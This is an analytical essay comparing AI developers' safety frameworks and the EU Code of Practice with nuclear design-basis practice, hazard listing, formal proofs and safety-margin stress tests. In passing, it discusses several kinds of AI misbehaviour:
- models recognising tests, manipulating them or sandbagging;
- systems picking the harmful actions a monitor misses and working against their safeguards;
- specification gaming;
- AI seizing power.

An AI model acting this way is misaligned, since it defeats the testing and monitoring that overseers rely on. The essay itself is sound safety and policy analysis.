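The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic no longer sets out lists of controls for future levels of capability, which it found "overly rigid". It describes instead what a developer should be able to argue, and about whom:

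- If a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument must cover individuals and relatively small teams.
- If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the argument must also cover well-funded teams, which probably requires security close to RAND's SL4.
- If it could automate AI research, the argument must also cover the leading states, malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, and the AI models themselves.

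The recommendations therefore again cover the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025, at least for the most capable models. But they are meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For the first two cases, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the third, it promises to research much stronger security and to log its internal AI work extensively.

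The choice of adversary also depends on politics. Under the recommendations, a developer does not need to defend its weights against states or companies already bound by a credible safety regime. If that regime collapsed, the required level of security could rise suddenly, even if the model and the attackers' skills stayed the same.

### The European security goal

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer whose model could pose large-scale risks to define a "security goal" that specifies the threat actors its security is meant to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

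This minimum is close to RAND's OC3, though the Code doesn't specify a number of people or a budget. Unlike Anthropic, the Code doesn't exclude staff with access to the weights. A signatory could still interpret "insider threats" narrowly, but it would have to do so in a document that regulators can ask to see. The reference to expected capabilities is also useful, because a security goal based only on today's model might already be too weak for the one in training.

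### How companies tie safeguards to capability

A security goal describes the attacker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds to define the level of AI capability that safeguards are set against, but they attach different requirements to those thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds for each of the three kinds of ability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model is "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. An internal group of experts reviews the evidence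 and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". Its tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches one. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind ties these levels to RAND's scale. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it.

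AI developers set their safeguards against different adversaries even where the danger is similar. Google DeepMind recommended SL2, which stops opportunistic professionals, for a model that helps people with little training make biological weapons. For a similar ability, Anthropic's 2025 policy also required protection against organised crime and terrorists, but not against the employees with the best access. The choice also depends on how much risk each organisation will accept, as it does for the NRC and the Department of Energy.

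A test has to be able to detect when a model reaches a threshold, and this is hardest for AI research. Under the current policy, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if two years' worth of normal AI progress happens in one year, plausibly because of automation. If models normally gain a factor of 9 each year from more computing power and better algorithms, they would have to gain a factor of about 81 (9 × 9) in that year.

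The baseline for the doubling is the fastest pace over at least three model generations to which AI contributed little. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". For example, METR estimated the recent acceleration at Anthropic using a different baseline, but its interval ran from well below two to well above it, so the estimate could not show whether the company had crossed a twofold threshold.

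### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

While a model is below a threshold, a developer can justify light safeguards by showing that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, called this an inability argument. Anthropic did not use the term in its 2025 policy, but set out what such an argument needs:

1. Threat models. The developer identifies the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause harm, and the abilities each one requires.
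2. Tests. It shows that the model lacks those abilities, and that the failures aren't the result of a badly designed test.
3. Elicitation. It tries to get the best performance out of the model, with the tools and further training that a realistic attacker could use. Testers work on a version without safety training, since a refusal could hide an ability.
4. Forecasts. It estimates informally how much better the model could become before the next round of tests.

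If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a developer with poor tests has to add safeguards. The opposite rule would give it a reason to keep its tests poor.

The argument resembles the nuclear engineer's search for a bounding case, but it has to show that a model cannot do something from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at an essential step in making a weapon. By the same 5 per cent test as for a clean service record, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, since (1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that fails because it lacks knowledge may keep failing. But to rule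 out success by persistent attackers, a developer needs either many more test attempts or a good explanation of why the model fails.

The third step is the most fragile, because it assumes that testers do at least as well as attackers would later. A jailbreaker may find a better technique months after release. Anthropic's current policy also warns that AI models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If a model can do that, failing a test is no longer good evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

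Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve. In 2025, Anthropic was willing to use a simpler test to rule out that a model had reached either of its two AI research thresholds. The model passed this test if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR's central estimates of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 later fell within or above that range. METR used different tasks, but Anthropic could no longer rule out the thresholds so easily for such models.

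In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, instead of relying only on its judgment that the model fell below the threshold.

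Anthropic's current recommendations follow the same progression for models that might sabotage the work of a company or government. Early arguments for approval can rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As that becomes harder to show, the developer adds code review, monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Because an inability argument supports approval only temporarily, the developer has to build its replacement before the tests become inconclusive.

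### Side by side with a design-basis threat

The table compares these arrangements with the American design-basis threat for nuclear plants. Its entries for the companies are based mostly on Anthropic, whose rules on oversight are unusually detailed.

| | Nuclear design-basis threat | SL5 draft | Company frameworks | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | NRC staff propose it and commissioners vote | A nonprofit task force, with advice from industry and government | The company; at Anthropic, the board approves changes | Each signatory, above a minimum in the Code |
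| Who checks it? | NRC inspectors, using mock attacks | The developer's own security chief or site manager accredits its buildings | Mainly the company's executives; outsiders review some reports | The EU's AI Office |
| What does it exclude? | Enemy states and attacks from the air | For now, measures specific to misaligned AI | Under ASL-3, states that target the company and insiders with access to weights | No attacker by name |
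| Who answers for the excluded part? | The armed forces, police and other federal agencies | The authors of later versions | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| When do they revise it? | Staff review the threat twice a year | In later versions, with no fixed date | Whenever the company decides; Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023 | Signatories review their frameworks at least yearly |

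The largest difference is in who is responsible for defending against the excluded threats. When the NRC leaves an airliner attack out of a plant's duties, it can cite the roles of the Department of Defense and airline security. When Anthropic left targeted attacks by states out of ASL-3, it argued that those states would gain little from the model, and it did not ask any government to take over the defence. If that argument fails for a later model, nobody has a duty to defend against those attacks. Thiergart and colleagues come closest to addressing this by identifying where companies may need government help, but their draft cannot oblige a government to provide it.

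Checking is also much weaker in AI. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and another senior official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outside review is required only if the company's overseers request one, or if a model can automate AI research and the company withholds so much from the report on it that readers can't judge the conclusions. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

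AI companies revise their envelopes faster than the NRC does. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Fast revision is necessary when models change this quickly, but a company that can revise its envelope whenever it wants can also revise it to fit what it has already built. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening its safety goals simply because it has failed to meet them, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has weakened them for that reason.

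### Borrowed terms and missing assurance

Khlaaf and West (2025) make a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of "safety revisionism", which is using the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it means. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where an official who reads "safety case" may assume that a system meets established defence standards.

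In safety engineering, public bodies first decide how much risk is tolerable in a particular use. Engineers then build a safety case to show that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's framework reversed this order by deriving a target from the safety case. They also criticise companies for claiming that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating an acceptable probability. For contrast, they cite the Safety Integrity Levels that engineers use for protective equipment. A device at the third of the four levels may fail 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the times it is needed.

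They care as much about who decides as about how the decision is made. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with estimating the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators then decide whether to accept it. An AI company that sets its own threshold both estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it.

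The charge is largely right about assurance. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to test its safeguards with simulated attackers but, as a footnote explained, did not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the criteria for passing. In the NRC's mock attacks, by contrast, the attackers' means are fixed in advance and an outside body runs the test. None of the three companies' frameworks states how often a safeguard may fail.

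However, Khlaaf and West describe nuclear practice as more orderly than it is, at least in how it deals with attackers. The NRC did not derive its design-basis threat from a tolerable number of deaths, and its commissioners had no written criteria for where to set the limit. A Safety Integrity Level would also be hard to apply to a misuse filter, because attackers choose which requests to send. A filter that fails on 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests for dangerous information may fail every time against someone who has found a way to bypass it.

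Their demand for a specific use also applies more strongly to some safeguards than to others. A general-purpose model has no single application, so it's hard to show that it is safe in the engineering sense. Guarding a file of weights against an OC3 attacker is a much better defined task, which an inspector could test by giving a hired team of ten a few months and $1 million.

The best defence of these frameworks is that outsiders can criticise an explicit envelope. Anyone could compare the 2025 list of attackers with RAND's classes and see that Anthropic had dropped the employees with the best access from the list. A company that promised only "industry-leading security" could have made the same change without outsiders noticing. This benefit depends on detail, and the current policy is less detailed in places, referring to "relatively small teams" and "strong" arguments. Anthropic admits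 that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

The complaint that fixed lists are too rigid is fair for controls, because defence techniques change, but it is a weaker reason for describing attackers loosely. The NRC specifies the attackers in detail and lets each plant work out how to defeat them. An AI company could do the same by specifying the attackers' budget, team size and level of inside access.

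An explicit envelope can also mislead readers who take an attacker's inclusion in it as proof that the safeguard would stop that attacker. Anthropic is closer to its critics on how to remedy this than their language suggests. It concludes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Khlaaf and West would go further and have public bodies also decide how much risk is acceptable.

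## Whether the ways AI can fail can be listed in advance

A design basis starts from a list of things that could go wrong, and it may be impossible to write that list for a general-purpose model, even one that never changes. This objection would remain if every AI developer stopped training new models. The objection that the hazard keeps changing would lose much of its force, because the record of what existing models do would grow longer each year.

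Touzet and colleagues put this most directly. They call the finite list of accidents that a deterministic analysis requires "unworkable" for advanced AI, and give three reasons:

- General-purpose models can behave in so many ways, and may develop such unexpected abilities, that analysts cannot settle on a complete and stable list.
- Models can find ways around rules, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold.
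- Nobody can directly test some catastrophes, such as people losing control of an AI system, and it is hard to know which observations would give warning of them.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, agree about the first of these. They argue that frontier AI developers cannot specify and bound the ways their systems fail, as nuclear and aerospace engineers can, because the systems have general abilities and work in open-ended settings.

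### Too many ways to fail

Nuclear engineers have never had a complete list of possible failures either, so they rely on bounding cases. An emergency cooling system that can handle the worst pipe breaks should also handle a leak nobody thought of, provided the operators leave it running, because both involve water escaping from the same reactor.

AI misuse has no common mechanism of this kind. Suppose testers confirm that a filter blocks questions about the 20 most dangerous known viruses. It may still let through a question about a milder virus, or about breaking into a water company's network. These requests are less dangerous, but the filter may fail on them because they differ from the ones tested. Testing a short list in place of a longer one is enough only if somebody shows that the same safeguard handles both in the same way.

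For common failures, analysts can at least estimate how incomplete their list is. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of failures seen

If a company has logged 200 failures, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 15 per cent. This estimate assumes that failures keep coming from the same source, which is reasonable at most until the next model arrives. It also doesn't account for severity, so a company can learn very little from a log of wrong answers and broken code about the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

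Jackson and colleagues argue that if analysts model only some of the ways a system could cause harm, their total risk estimate is a lower bound. If they correctly estimate expected yearly losses of $2 million, $3 million and $5 million for three scenarios, the true total is at least $10 million, but it could be $11 million or $500 million. Workshop participants found no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts share a detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK. They have no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control.

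A lower bound on total risk is still useful for choosing between safeguards. If one safeguard would prevent $6 million of the known losses and another $2 million, a developer has some reason to start with the first. But a developer who wants to show that the total risk is acceptably low needs an upper bound, and adding scenarios to the list does not produce one.

### Rules with loopholes

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, a program learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the program steered in circles and hit the same few targets repeatedly. Its designers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, and the failure involved no deception.

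The safety researcher Steven Byrnes extends this problem in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) Byrnes's former colleagues at an engineering firm built a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as measure one quantity every so many milliseconds within stated limits of noise and drift.

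Byrnes contrasts this with an AGI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Such an AGI would be valuable largely because it did things its owners had not known to ask for, so they could not write down in advance what it should do in each situation.

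The essay is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2022 called for hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in various applications and what errors are acceptable. Byrnes also argues against the narrower idea that developers only need to specify what an AI must not do, such as break the law. A capable AI that follows the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, the single instruction "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. In either case, nobody knows how to make the AI follow its instructions with the reliability that engineers expect of a spacecraft.

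I think the dilemma is overstated. People who agree about the spirit of a rule may still disagree about a particular case, and the model, and anyone inspecting it, can learn from a detailed document which answer the developer intended. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI companies already write such long specifications, covering requests about weapons, medical advice and much else. But Byrnes is right that writing a better specification does not show that the model will follow it, so a design basis needs both a detailed specification and evidence that the model will follow it.

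Loopholes are also a bigger problem for some boundaries than for others. An agent (an AI model that acts on its own through software tools) may misinterpret an instruction not to spend more than £1,000. But if its only source of money is a prepaid card with £1,000 on it, it can't exceed the limit however it interprets the instruction.

### Accidents that nobody can stage

Engineers can study reactor accidents without causing one at a power station. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American researchers deliberately caused losses of coolant in a small test reactor in Idaho and used the measurements to check the computer models that analysts apply to full-sized plants. They could learn about large reactors from a small one because they understood the physics well enough to allow for the difference in size.

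Byrnes similarly says that tests on high-reliability projects are meant to produce many measurements that engineers can compare with their predictions. A mismatch shows them that their theory has left something out, while a bare pass tells them much less. The spacecraft's sensor package worked the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, although the team could not test it there beforehand. So a project can succeed without a full-scale test if a good theory connects the tests engineers can run to the conditions they cannot reproduce.

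AI developers have no such theory. Byrnes expects the gap between test and use to be very large for AGI, because no safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of AGIs are inventing new technologies and could permanently seize power. He does not think gradual progress would help. He argues that if you are worried a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, and so on, should not reassure you.

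The analogy is convincing for tests that only show whether the atmosphere caught fire. It would be weaker if physicists could measure how quickly the reaction in the surrounding air died out after each small explosion, and knew how that depended on the size of the bomb. For loss of control, developers would need a similar quantity that they could measure in weak models and that approached the danger point predictably. Touzet and colleagues emphasise how difficult it is to identify one.

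The problem is less severe for misuse. Testers can break a cyber attack into steps and measure how well a model performs each one on an isolated network. They may not think of every attack, but they can observe the model attempting those they do.

### Guarantees for the gravest risks

Touzet and colleagues call a list of design-basis accidents unworkable, but they still want deterministic guarantees against the worst outcomes. Each of the five industries they reviewed requires a system to survive certain events, however unlikely. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies submarines only on evidence that somebody can verify from observations, measurements or tests, so it does not rely on probability estimates, which nobody can verify.

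They conclude that some AI harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove they cannot happen. Since no one can do this today, they call for urgent research into AI systems whose safety can be verified. The two positions are consistent, because a guarantee can be necessary even when it is unavailable.

However, none of their examples achieves a probability of zero. The airliner rule requires a safe climb if one engine fails, but not if all of them do. The Navy's stated aim is "maximum reasonable assurance". A deterministic guarantee shows only that the system survives if certain assumptions hold, and the remaining risk is that they do not.

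The submarine case also partly counts against them. Submarine engineers sometimes use probabilities when a technology is too new to have a verified record, for instance to assess the risk of fire in lithium-ion batteries. A frontier model is more like a new type of battery than a steel hull. This precedent supports using rough estimates until something better exists, although certification of the submarine itself depends on verifiable evidence.

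Touzet and colleagues give a good reason not to wait, though only in a footnote. They suspect AI will become dangerous enough to need guarantees at about the same time as it becomes too capable to evaluate properly, because models will either get top marks on the available tests or deliberately underperform on them. Estimates would then be least reliable when the stakes were highest. They leave policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable, so they don't settle whether a developer should go ahead if the guarantees aren't ready.

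### When the system works against its own safeguard

A reactor does not try to defeat its emergency cooling. An AI system might work against a safeguard that blocks something it is pursuing, whether because it has goals its developers did not intend or because it is carrying out an instruction too single-mindedly. This changes how the probabilities combine. For a single task:

chance of harm = chance that the system attempts something harmful × chance that the safeguard fails, given the attempt

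Suppose a system attempts a harmful action in one task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one in 100 of the harmful actions that testers choose at random. If the attempts resemble the test cases, harm occurs in one task out of 100,000. If the system can predict which harmful actions the monitor will miss, and attempts only those, every attempt succeeds and harm occurs in one task out of 1,000. The monitor has not changed, but the 1 per cent miss rate measured in testing no longer applies to the actions the system attempts.

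When one flood disables both a pump and its backup, engineers can look for the shared cause and remove it. An AI system's own choices can also make several safeguards fail together, but if engineers close one gap, the system may choose another. In this respect the system resembles an attacker who watches a site's gates before picking one, except that it may already be doing authorised work inside.

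In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing the risks of an AI system to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". They argue that standard calculations based on the failure rates of parts are insufficient, since an AI system can discover and exploit weaknesses that nobody knew about. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated for a model whose weights stay fixed in service, though it can still behave differently when it gets new tools, new information or a memory of earlier tasks.

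Tests also become less informative if a model can recognise them and behave well while being tested. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model would work against its safeguards. If the developer's tests would expose 90 per cent of such models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.1 per cent. If such models can often recognise a test, so that the tests expose only 10 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.1 per cent, even though the developer sees the same clean result.

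A developer that doesn't know how likely a model is to work against it can still plan by assuming that the model is a hostile insider. Nuclear plants must prepare for such an insider under the NRC's design-basis threat. The developer can then specify the model's access and skill, and test whether the safeguards still hold. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues developed this approach in *AI Control* (2023).

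This makes the list more manageable, because it is easier to write down what a model can access than everything it might do. Accounting for the model's skill is harder, because the people or models that play the insider in tests must be at least as good at the role as the real model. That becomes difficult to arrange once the real model is the most capable one available.

### Restricting where the system operates

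A developer could also avoid having to list every failure of a general-purpose system by giving it a narrower job. Makers of automated cars limit the job by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. A car that can drive safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model as a whole because it has too many uses, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. Under her proposal, assessors would describe each intended use and then assess its hazards. The description would cover the application,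 the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, such as age or disability, and the assets at stake.

Limiting a model to one task makes the list of ways it can fail much shorter. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise doctors' letters, its staff can name most of the serious errors, such as leaving out an allergy, confusing two patients or exposing a private record.

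The domain protects people only if the system does something safe when it reaches the domain's edge. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, requires the car to request that the driver take over when it can no longer continue. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 167 metres in that time, so its designers must show that it can keep driving safely for at least ten seconds after the request.

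A chatbot can refuse a request immediately, which is usually a safe way to stop. Stopping safely is harder for an agent in the middle of a long task. If it is transferring patient records between two hospital systems, stopping halfway could do more harm than finishing. The developer would have to design safe stopping points into the task and make sure someone was available to take over.

Something must also detect that the system has left its domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, explain that experts can often state the range of a single condition, such as altitude, but struggle to describe how conditions interact. A safe landing speed, for example, depends on both weather and visibility. Their method builds the domain from recorded conditions instead. It scores a new condition x by its closeness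 to each of the recorded ones:

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

Here αᵢ(x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close x is to recorded condition i. Suppose x scores 0.6 for one recorded condition, 0.5 for another and almost 0 for the rest. The total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the threshold is 0.7, x is inside the domain. With scores of 0.2 and 0.1, the total would be 0.28 and x would be outside. If the total is too high for a condition known to be outside the domain, the method reduces the reach of the nearest recorded conditions until the total is low enough. Christensen and colleagues tried this on artificial data and on a real problem from aviation.

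It is much less clear how to apply such a method to a general-purpose model. Altitude and speed have natural scales, but a harmless question and a dangerous one may differ by only a few words. A chemistry student and a poisoner may even ask the same question. Some users will also try to take the model outside its domain, and anyone who steals the weights can ignore the domain altogether.

Byrnes raised another difficulty when a commenter suggested making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks. He compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. It is better than nothing, but if people are going to drive the car fast in cold rain, engineers need to prepare it for that. Companies have a strong financial reason to give AI wider and less predictable jobs. Khlaaf would presumably reply that each wider job needs its own assessment before anyone relies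 on the system to do it. That is a sound rule, but a developer with millions of customers can't apply it alone, so the businesses that build products on the model would have to do most of the assessments.

### Limiting the consequences

Designers can sometimes limit the damage from a failure even if they did not list it in advance. SUBSAFE aims to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the boat can recover if it floods. The ability to recover helps even if nobody foresaw the cause of the flooding.

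Another commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested a related approach, developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Engineers specify the outcomes they cannot accept and the states in which those outcomes become possible, rather than everything a system should do. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers must prevent it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm, but they do not need to predict every reason someone might carry it outside.

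The prepaid card works the same way. An agent with only £1,000 to spend can lose no more than that through the card, whether it misreads a price, obeys a criminal or pursues a goal of its own. A single limit covers all these causes, so the developer can state a design basis without listing them. The draft SL5 standard includes a limit of this kind, a cap on how fast data can leave the network that holds a model's weights.

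A company that lets 10,000 agents spend up to £1,000 each could lose £10 million if they all make the same mistake, so it also needs a limit on their total spending. That limit must be outside the agents' control, which is difficult to ensure if some of them help run the company's payment system.

The most serious gap concerns information. Limits on money, speed or access do little to contain the harm that a few paragraphs of advice could do, and nobody can take the advice back once a user has read it. A safeguard later in the chain may work better. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, whichever AI model or textbook the customer used. But the AI developer does not control those companies, so it can't count their screening in its own design basis without some assurance that the screening works and will continue.

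Legislators also describe AI risks by their consequences. California's SB 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. This definition identifies outcomes for developers to worry about, but it does not block them the way a prepaid card blocks overspending. A business that wants an AGI to run a whole company would lose most of the protection of tight limits, because it would have to give the AGI a large budget and broad access.

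### Indexing hazards by the properties of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm. They propose a systematic search instead, using an index with four main categories, which are the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and surroundings, and the parts of society or nature it could affect. Each category divides into narrower ones over five levels, down to individual hazards. The entries at the lowest level are only examples, and assessors add others that suit their system.

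The assessors then take one property at a time and imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay as they are. For instance, they might ask what harm would become possible if a model reasoned no better than today but had direct access to a bank's payment system. They consider the harm a model could do both when it fails and when it works well. They also look for properties that are more dangerous in combination. Finally, they place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, such as one spanning a factor of ten, because there is too little data for exact figures.

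Imagining a property at its maximum is close to a nuclear engineer's bounding case, but someone still has to decide what level is plausible. Assessors can also examine only a sample of the possible combinations, because an index with 50 properties has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

A complete set of categories is not a complete list of hazards. Every accident in a building happens on one of its floors, but a list of the floors doesn't identify the accidents. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad coverage over detailed analysis, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That choice is reasonable when the main worry is an overlooked hazard, but it is less suitable for showing that a particular safeguard is strong enough.

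The index could be most useful for keeping an assessment up to date. An inspector can see which entries nobody has examined. If a developer gives an existing model a new tool, the assessors can begin with the entries on tools and their combinations instead of starting over. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", though Wisakanto is an author of both papers. A more independent test would be to give the same AI system to two teams, one with the index and one without, and compare the hazards they find.

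### Proving that a system is safe

Engineers sometimes verify ordinary software by proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Khlaaf explains that this method does not carry over directly to AI, because such proofs depend on engineers being able to work out what a system does from its design. The design of a machine-learning model determines how the model learns, not what it will learn.

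Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a way around this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Touzet and colleagues cite as a research programme to build on. It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification, according to the world model.

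The verifier does not need to understand how the AI reached its decision. Suppose an AI proposes settings for an electricity grid. A separate program calculates the load on every power line under those settings and rejects any plan that would overload one. Engineers have to trust the checking program and its description of the grid, but not the AI. This is especially useful if the AI might work against its safeguards, because the validity of a proof does not depend on the motives of the system that produced it.

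A proof also covers every case that the world model allows, including cases nobody has imagined. In effect, it replaces a list of possible failures with a list of assumptions. For example, the grid calculation might assume that each line can carry its normal load, which a heatwave could make false. Failing to question an assumption can do as much damage as leaving an accident off a list. But there are often fewer assumptions than possible failures, and operators can monitor whether some of them hold, for example by measuring the temperature of the lines.

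Many of the most serious AI risks involve people, and human societies lack the good mathematical descriptions that exist for electricity grids, computer chips and small programs. Nobody can currently write a world model that would let us prove that an answer about chemistry will never help a poisoner, or that an AGI running a company will not gradually gain dangerous power. Byrnes's difficulty with specifications also applies here, because a correct proof can still establish the wrong thing.

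Proofs about neural networks themselves are at an early stage. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny networks of the general type used in language models. The networks' only task was to find the largest of a few numbers. AI models have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which should make verification easier, but people will still have to decide what to prove and whether the assumptions match the world. For now, a developer may be able to prove useful things about the software and network connections around a frontier model, but not about everything the model might do.

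## Measuring how far beyond its design basis a safeguard holds

A safeguard that meets its design basis may fail just beyond it or hold far beyond it, and passing a test at the design basis doesn't show which. Where developers cannot prove that a safeguard works, they can still try to find the point at which it fails, and so measure its margin. Nuclear engineers mostly do this by calculation, because they can't flood a working power station as a test. AI developers can repeatedly test their actual safeguards to failure, which ought to make margin easier to measure, although choosing a scale for it is harder than running the tests.

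### Where a reactor's margin comes from

In a loss-of-coolant analysis, pessimistic assumptions make the calculated temperature higher than the fuel would probably reach, and the regulator sets the limit below the temperature at which the cladding would fail. Suppose the fuel in a hypothetical plant would peak at 1,700 °F, the pessimistic calculation gives 2,050 °F, the limit is 2,200 °F, and the cladding would fail at 2,500 °F. An inspector who compares the calculation with the limit sees a margin of 150 degrees. The actual margin to failure is 800 degrees, because the assumptions add 350 degrees and the gap between the limit and failure adds 300.

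A plant can have a large margin against high temperatures and almost none against flooding. To find a cliff edge, where a slightly more severe hazard causes far more damage, analysts raise the hazard a little at a time and check whether the damage grows in proportion. For example, a 5.9-metre flood might ruin a car park, while a 6-metre flood reaches the switchgear and stops every pump. An analyst who calculates only the effects of the 5-metre design flood would miss this.

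### The European stress tests

In March 2011, two weeks after the Fukushima accident, the European Union's heads of government asked for a safety review of all the EU's nuclear plants. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators that coordinated the work, describes these "stress tests" as targeted reassessments of safety margins. The Belgian regulator set out the procedure in FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011). In outline, a plant's operator had to:

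1. State the earthquake and flood that the plant was designed for, explain how engineers chose them, and check that the plant complied.
2. Assume the worst operating state that the plant's rules allow, with every reactor on the site in trouble at once if one event could plausibly affect them all.
3. Find the severity of earthquake above which the plant would unavoidably lose a basic safety function or suffer severe fuel damage, and the highest flood it could withstand without such damage.
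4. Identify weak points and cliff edges, such as water overtopping a dike, and any changes that would remove them.
5. Take away the sources of electricity and cooling water one after another, however unlikely their loss, and record how long the fuel would last.

If a plant is designed for a 5-metre flood and loses its cooling at 6.5 metres, its margin is 1.5 metres, or 30 per cent. The last step gives a margin in hours. FANC told operators to assume that light portable equipment could not arrive for 24 hours, or heavy equipment for 72. A plant whose fuel would be damaged after 14 hours therefore could not rely on a pump from elsewhere.

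The procedure doesn't require an estimate of how often such floods happen, which makes it attractive for AI. But even the nuclear industry found it difficult. Operators had until the end of October 2011 to finish, and FANC let them use engineering judgement where studies weren't ready. ENSREG (2012) reported that the tests had covered compliance with the design basis well, but that national methods differed significantly and assessors had struggled with margins and cliff edges beyond the design basis. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2011), found that operators had concentrated on showing compliance and identifying improvements, and had not yet calculated margins in detail. According to the trade publication NS Energy, a few countries had quantified their margins up to the cliff edge, while most claimed only in general terms that their margins were sufficient.

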